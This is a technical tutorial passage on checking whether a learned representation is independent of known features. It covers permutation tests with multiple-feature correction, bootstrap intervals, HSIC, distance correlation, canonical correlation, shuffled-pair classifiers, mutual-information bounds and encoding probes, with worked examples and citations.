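When a researcher tests 15 features, some may score above the usual 5% threshold by chance. To correct for this, the researcher records the highest score among all the features in each permutation, then compares every real score with the 95th percentile of these maxima. This also accounts for correlations among the features, because each recording's features stay together in the shuffle.

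In the example above, the threshold is about −0.064 for one feature and about −0.045 for the highest of 15 unrelated features. For correlated features, it lies between the two. A feature that scored −0.03 would therefore count as predictable even after the correction. If some features have much wider null distributions than others, the maximum will usually come from them. It is then better to subtract each feature's null mean from its score and divide by its null standard deviation before taking the maximum.

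**5. Bootstrapping over people or recordings.** To estimate the real score's precision, the researcher draws test people at random with replacement, keeping all of each person's recordings, and recomputes the score a few thousand times. If each person contributed only one recording, this is the same as drawing recordings. Treating related recordings as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. With 20 recordings per person and errors correlated at 0.5 within each person, the interval would be about a third of its proper width.

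This interval accounts for chance in which people are in the test set, but not in which people are in the training set. Hawinkel and colleagues derive a standard error for cross-validated R-squared that accounts for both. It also allows for the correlation between the probe's error and the mean's error, which arises because both are measured on the same recordings. They also describe a one-sided test of whether R-squared is above zero. That test shows whether the model predicts better than the mean, not whether f and g are related. The probe that scored −0.040 would fail it even though f and g are dependent.

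**6. Compare the upper limit with the negligible limit.** The upper end of the bootstrap interval is a limit on the probe's score, and the researcher still has to convert it into a limit on the dependence. For least squares, solving the earlier formula for r gives

r = 1 − (1 − score)(n − p − 2)/(n − 2)

In the example, the upper 95% limit on the score is about −0.006. Although negative, this corresponds to an r of about 0.08, far above the 0.02 limit for a negligible r. Even if the probe had scored exactly −0.094, the upper limit on r would have been about 0.027, so no result from this experiment could have established independence to within 0.02.

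For other probes, the researcher can plant in g a dependence of exactly the negligible size, as described for the control runs, and repeat the test many times. If the real score is below 95% of the planted scores, a dependence of that size and form is unlikely. If the planted and permuted scores overlap heavily, the test needs more data or a better probe.

The table applies when the researcher has followed all six steps and also probed a baseline model. "Null range" means the middle 95% of the permuted scores, with the correction for several features where it applies.

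| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Positive score, above the null range | g depends on the feature. |
| Negative score, above the null range | g depends on the feature, but the probe fits too much noise to beat the mean. |
| One feature above the corrected threshold, the others within the null range | g is not independent of the known features taken together, even if the average is near zero. |
| Within the null range, upper limit below the negligible limit, baseline clearly higher | In this population, any dependence of the kind the probe can detect is negligible, and the penalty probably reduced it. |
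| Within the null range, upper limit below the negligible limit, baseline equally low | Any dependence of the kind the probe can detect is negligible, but the penalty gets no credit for it. |
| Within the null range, upper limit above the negligible limit | Undecided. The test needs more data or a better probe. |
| Below the null range | The training and test data probably differ, or a few predictions are extreme. The score says nothing about independence until the researcher finds the cause. |
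| Permuted scores clearly above zero on average | Information has leaked between training and test data, or the scoring is faulty. The real score is unusable. |

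## Checking the result with other tests of dependence

A probe can score zero on every known feature even though the learned representation g depends on the features jointly. This happens, for example, when the features are two independent fair coin flips, coded as +1 or −1, and g is their product. A second test that compares the whole list of known features f with the whole list g can detect this dependence.

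The second test should also differ from the penalty used in training, because training can lower a measure of dependence without removing the dependence. Beer and colleagues trained the encoder to lower HSIC and then checked it with a probe. Suppose g has two numbers: an exact copy of the heart rate, scaled to a variance of 1, and an unrelated quantity with a standard deviation of 10. HSIC depends on the distances between recordings, and the unrelated quantity accounts for nearly all of the distance. If both are normally distributed, HSIC is about 0.002, compared with 0.10 when g contains only the copy. In a batch of 32 recordings, the size used for the heart data, two unrelated quantities have an HSIC of about 0.01 by chance, so the penalty would do little to remove the copy, even though a linear probe would recover the heart rate perfectly.

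### HSIC

To use HSIC as a test on m recordings, the researcher takes these steps:

1. Divide every known feature and every number in g by its standard deviation, so that no single one dominates the distances.
2. For each pair of recordings i and j, compute how similar their known features are, Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖²/σ²). Compute Lᵢⱼ from their representations in the same way, with a separate width σ.
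3. Centre L by subtracting its row and column averages and adding back its overall average.
4. Multiply K and the centred L entry by entry, and average the m² products.
5. Shuffle the known features among the recordings, repeat step 4 several hundred times, and compare the real value with the shuffled ones.

In matrix notation, step 4 gives

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / m²

where H is the identity matrix with 1/m subtracted from every entry.

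HSIC detects the joint dependence in the example of the two coin flips. Let the similarity be 1 for identical values and 0 otherwise. Two recordings agree on both flips a quarter of the time, and on g half the time. If f and g were independent, the recordings would agree on both f and g an eighth of the time. Because the flips determine g, the recordings actually agree on both a quarter of the time, and HSIC is the difference, 1/8. HSIC between g and either flip alone is 0.

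The permutations are needed to interpret the raw value, because the value expected by chance depends on the number of recordings. Chance typically gives about 0.01 with 32 recordings but only about 0.0003 with 1,000. In *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues found that a gamma distribution fitted to the chance values worked as well as 200 permutations and took about a hundredth of the computation. In *A Permutation-Free Kernel Independence Test*, Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas (2022) offer another way to avoid permutations.

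The width σ is usually set to the median distance between recordings. If σ is far too small, every recording resembles only itself. If it is far too large, HSIC measures only covariances. Rindt, Sejdinovic and Steinsaltz (2020), in *Consistency of permutation tests for HSIC and dHSIC*, prove that the test's chance of detecting a dependence approaches 1 as the sample grows. The sample may have to be enormous, however. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Representations for Independence Testing*, give the extreme example of two otherwise unrelated numbers that share the same fifteenth decimal place. A test based on ordinary distances would need an impractically large sample to detect this dependence.

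HSIC with the median width can also miss relations in less extreme cases. In one simulation by Xu and colleagues, only one number on each side was related to the other side, and the rest were noise. HSIC detected the relation reliably with four numbers in total, but not with ten. Xu and colleagues therefore use part of the data to train networks that transform both lists before the similarities are computed. The networks are trained to make HSIC as large as possible relative to its random error, and the permutation test then uses the remaining data. This learned kernel needed far fewer test recordings on the harder problems.

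HSIC needs a lot of memory for large samples. With 10,000 recordings, each table of similarities has 100 million entries and takes up about 800 megabytes. With 100,000 recordings, it takes up 80 gigabytes, so the researcher has to use a subsample or an approximation.

### Distance correlation

Distance correlation uses the distances themselves and has no width to choose. The researcher computes the distance between every two recordings, once for f and once for g, centres both tables and averages their products. The result estimates

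dCov²(f, g) = E[‖f − f′‖ ‖g − g′‖] + E‖f − f′‖ E‖g − g′‖ − 2E[‖f − f′‖ ‖g − g″‖]

where one and two primes mark two other recordings drawn at random. Dividing by √(dCov²(f, f) × dCov²(g, g)) gives the squared distance correlation, which lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 only under independence. For the two coin flips and their product it is 0.28, while for either flip alone it is 0. Distance correlation is mathematically a version of HSIC with a particular kernel, so it has similar costs and weaknesses.

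Both measures can lose their main advantage, the ability to detect nonlinear dependence, when the lists are long. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension*, prove that with many numbers on both sides and comparatively few recordings, both measures are approximately proportional to the sum of the squared covariances between each number in f and each number in g, so they detect only linear dependence. This happens because all the distances are nearly equal in high dimensions, and any smooth function of distance is almost a straight line over such a narrow range. The theorem assumes that the numbers within each list are not too strongly related, which may not hold for a network's representation. With 512 numbers in g and only eight known features, the approximation would apply to g alone, but the tests could still miss a feature that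 depends on the square of a number in g.

Zhu and colleagues suggest computing the measure for each pair of numbers, one from each list, and adding up the results. *High-Dimensional Independence Testing via Maximum and Average Distance Correlations* (2020) recommends taking the maximum instead when only a small share of the pairs are dependent. Both approaches restore sensitivity to curved relations, but neither can detect the dependence when g is the product of two coin flips, because g is independent of each flip separately.

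### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis finds the weighted sum of the known features and the weighted sum of the numbers in g that have the highest correlation with each other. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

Canonical correlation can reveal a linear dependence that scores for predicting each feature separately nearly miss. Let u and v be unrelated quantities with variance 1, and let f₁ = u + 0.1v, f₂ = u and g = v. The best R-squared for predicting f₁ from g is 0.01, and for f₂ it is 0. But f₁ − f₂ = 0.1g, so the canonical correlation between the pair (f₁, f₂) and g is 1. Separate scores could easily miss a similar dependence when the known features overlap as much as the RR features do.

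Canonical correlation analysis takes seconds to run, but like least squares it overfits badly. With 1,000 recordings and 512 numbers in g, the first canonical correlation in the training data is above 0.7 even when the representation and the features are independent. The researcher should therefore compute the weights on one part of the data and the correlation on another. Even then, a result of zero rules out only linear correlation. In the example of the two coin flips, every canonical correlation is zero.

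### A classifier for true and shuffled pairs

Another approach turns the question into a classification task. If f and g are independent, a recording's true pair (g, f) has the same distribution as a pair made from two different recordings, and no classifier can tell them apart. If they are dependent, the distributions differ, whether the dependence involves one feature or several. Cai, Lei and Roeder (2021), in *Asymptotic Distribution-Free Independence Test for High Dimension Data*, carry out the test as follows:

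1. Split the recordings into two halves.
2. Within each half, make a second set of pairs by giving each recording the known features of the next one, and the last recording those of the first.
3. Train a classifier on the first half to tell true pairs from shuffled ones.
4. Apply it to the second half, and compute how often a true pair gets a higher score than a shuffled one. This share is the AUC.
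5. Compare the AUC with 0.5, using a standard error that allows for each recording appearing in both sets.

When g = f₁ × f₂, every true pair satisfies f₁ × f₂ × g = 1. In a shuffled pair, g comes from another recording, so the product is 1 only half the time. A classifier that has learned this rule gives half of the shuffled pairs a lower score than every true pair, and cannot distinguish the other half from true pairs. Its AUC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. With 100 test recordings, the standard error is about 0.04, so the test clearly detects the dependence, even though a probe for either feature scores zero.

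The classifier still has to find the rule. Each number has the same average in the true and shuffled pairs, so linear classifiers such as logistic regression do poorly. Ordinary decision trees can miss simple products, so they would have difficulty with the coin flips too. A small neural network can learn the rule from three numbers, but it would need much more data if g also contained 511 irrelevant numbers.

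Cai and colleagues tested their classifier method in simulations where the two sides were related only through the first number on each. With 1,000 samples and a linear relation, the classifier still worked with 500 numbers on each side, while distance correlation lost much of its power beyond about 200. With 100 numbers on each side and a relation that depended on a number's size but not its sign, the classifier did well and the alternatives had very low power, as would be expected for distance correlation from the theorem about high dimensions.

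Another comparison used 11,188 blood cells, each with 29,717 measurements of gene activity and 143,887 measurements of which DNA regions were accessible. The other tests ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes. The classifier took about 14 minutes and found overwhelming evidence of dependence.

A careless shuffle can make a dependent representation look independent. If a person's recordings are next to each other in the file, most shuffled pairs combine two recordings from the same person. These pairs look almost like true pairs, so the AUC stays near 0.5. The features in each shuffled pair should come from a different person than the representation does and, as with a probe, each person should be in only one half of the data.

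### Mutual-information estimators

Many modern estimators of mutual information also train a network on true and shuffled pairs. The network gives each pair a score s, and a formula converts the scores into a lower bound on the information. A common one, called InfoNCE, averages the following over K recordings:

ln [ exp(s(fᵢ, gᵢ)) / (average over j of exp(s(fᵢ, gⱼ))) ]

The InfoNCE estimate of mutual information can never exceed ln K nats, where K is the batch size, so a batch of 32 limits it to 5 bits. Xu and colleagues point out that in a permutation test, the denominators contribute the same total to every shuffled version. The test therefore only checks whether true pairs get higher average scores than random ones. This is close to what the shuffled-pair classifier does, so running both adds little.

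The attraction of these estimators is that they give a number in bits, but finite samples limit what that number can guarantee. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method whose lower bound is correct with 99% probability for every possible distribution. They prove that from N ≥ 50 samples, such a method will almost always report at most

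2 ln N + 5

in natural units, however much information there really is. That is about 27 bits for 1,000 recordings, and a thousand times as many would raise it only to 47. The proof uses the fact that N samples cannot distinguish a distribution over a vast number of values from one over roughly N² values, because rare values seldom repeat in either sample. They also found an error in the proof behind MINE, a popular neural estimator, which had promised accurate estimates from much smaller samples.

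This limit matters little for showing that g and f are dependent, since any lower bound above zero is enough. Claiming independence requires an upper bound near zero, which no method can guarantee without assumptions about the distribution. If the digits in the fifteenth decimal place are equally common, the two numbers in that example share about 3.3 bits, as much as two normal variables with an R-squared of 0.99, yet an estimator would still return approximately zero.

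### Predicting the representation from the known features

The researcher can also reverse the regression and predict every number in the representation g from the known features f. The reverse R-squared is the share of the variance in g that f accounts for, which is a different quantity from how well g predicts f.

| Representation of 512 numbers, each with variance 1 | Average R-squared, f from g | R-squared, g from f |
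|---|---|---|
| One number is the heart rate, the only known feature, and the rest are unrelated to it | 1 | 0.002 |
| Every number is a copy of the first of eight unrelated known features | 0.125 | 1 |

In the first row, g contains the heart rate exactly, but the heart rate makes up only 1/512 of g's variance. Multiplying the heart rate in g by 100 would raise the reverse score to 0.95 without adding any information. A low reverse score is therefore not evidence of independence.

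A reverse score clearly above zero on held-out data shows that the representation and the features are dependent, sometimes even when a probe fails to detect this. For the two coin flips, a nonlinear model given both flips predicts their product perfectly and scores 1.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, used this reverse regression, which they call an encoding probe, to study models of speech and text. They used ridge regression to predict each layer's numbers from groups of known features, such as acoustic measurements, speech sounds and the speaker's identity. They then left out one group at a time and measured how much the unexplained variance, 1 − R², increased.

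In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. But leaving out the speaker's identity increased the unexplained variance in the representation less than leaving out the speech sounds or the acoustic measurements. In the top layers of a version trained to recognise speakers, speech sounds accounted for almost none of the variance, but probes could still identify them better than chance, so those layers are not independent of speech sounds.

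Shuffling a group instead of leaving it out gave nearly the same results, so the increases were not due only to having fewer inputs. Group size still matters. When Shen and colleagues compressed the 100 numbers describing word meaning to 25, the group kept only about 57% of its contribution. Correlated groups can also substitute for each other, so a small increase does not mean that a group is unrelated to g.

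In *NeurEO*, van der Plas, Bakermans and Athanasiadis (2026) combined reverse regression with canonical correlation to study AlphaEarth embeddings of satellite data at 100 places in the United Kingdom. Each embedding describes a ten-metre square of land with 64 numbers. The known features were nine types of land cover and elevation. Least squares on these ten features explained 0.46 of the embeddings' variance on average, and a method based on canonical correlation explained 0.60.

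Only the 0.46 measures what the known features account for. To get the 0.60, van der Plas and colleagues found the ten weighted sums of the embedding that correlate best with land cover and elevation, then predicted the embedding from those sums. This partly predicts the embedding from itself. Ten sums of 64 unrelated numbers with equal variance would explain 10/64, or 0.16, of the variance even if land cover were unrelated to those numbers.

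If the two figures come from the same data, their ratio, 0.77, is a weighted average of the squared canonical correlations, so these ten directions are closely tied to land cover and elevation. The study doesn't describe a held-out test set. A model with ten inputs can't overfit many pixels by much, but neighbouring pixels are similar, so the figures might not hold in other places.

### Which tests to combine

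The best pair of tests depends on how many available recordings the encoder has not seen. The boundaries below are rough, and if each person has several recordings, they apply to the number of people instead.

| Fresh recordings | Tests to combine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1,000 | Ridge probe, and HSIC or distance correlation | The second test can use every recording, because it needs no training |
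| About 1,000 to 20,000 | The best of several tuned probes, and HSIC with a learned kernel | There is enough data to learn which relations to look for |
| More than 20,000 | Neural-network probe and shuffled-pair classifier | The classifier's running time grows roughly in proportion to the sample |

The comparison by Xu and colleagues supports this order. With small samples, tests that used all the data beat some of those that set part of it aside for training, and the reverse was true with large samples. If the sample is small, it helps to compress g to its ten or so main directions first, without using f, although this may discard a weak direction that matters. If the training penalty was HSIC, the researcher should try several kernel widths other than the one used in training, and take the highest standardised value across these widths in the real data and in each permutation.

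If the probe detects no dependence but the second test does, g is probably not independent of f. To check this, the researcher should shuffle the features between people and repeat the whole second test, which should no longer detect dependence. Repeating the second test on the unshuffled data, leaving out one known feature at a time, can show which features are involved. Probes for their squares, thresholds and products may then reveal the form of the relation.

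If the probe predicts a feature but the second test finds nothing, the representation still depends on that feature. The second test may have missed the dependence, either because the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) overlooked one informative dimension among 512 or because a classifier-based test had too little training data. But if a positive result from either test counts as dependence, two tests with a 5% false-alarm rate can together give a false alarm up to 10% of the time, so each should use a threshold of 2.5% to keep the combined rate at or below 5%.

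If neither the probe nor the second test finds dependence, the researcher can run both on a version of g with a dependence added deliberately, once in the linear form and once in the form hidden by a coin flip. If the second test misses an added dependence that the probe detects, its agreement with the probe on the original g is little extra evidence of independence.
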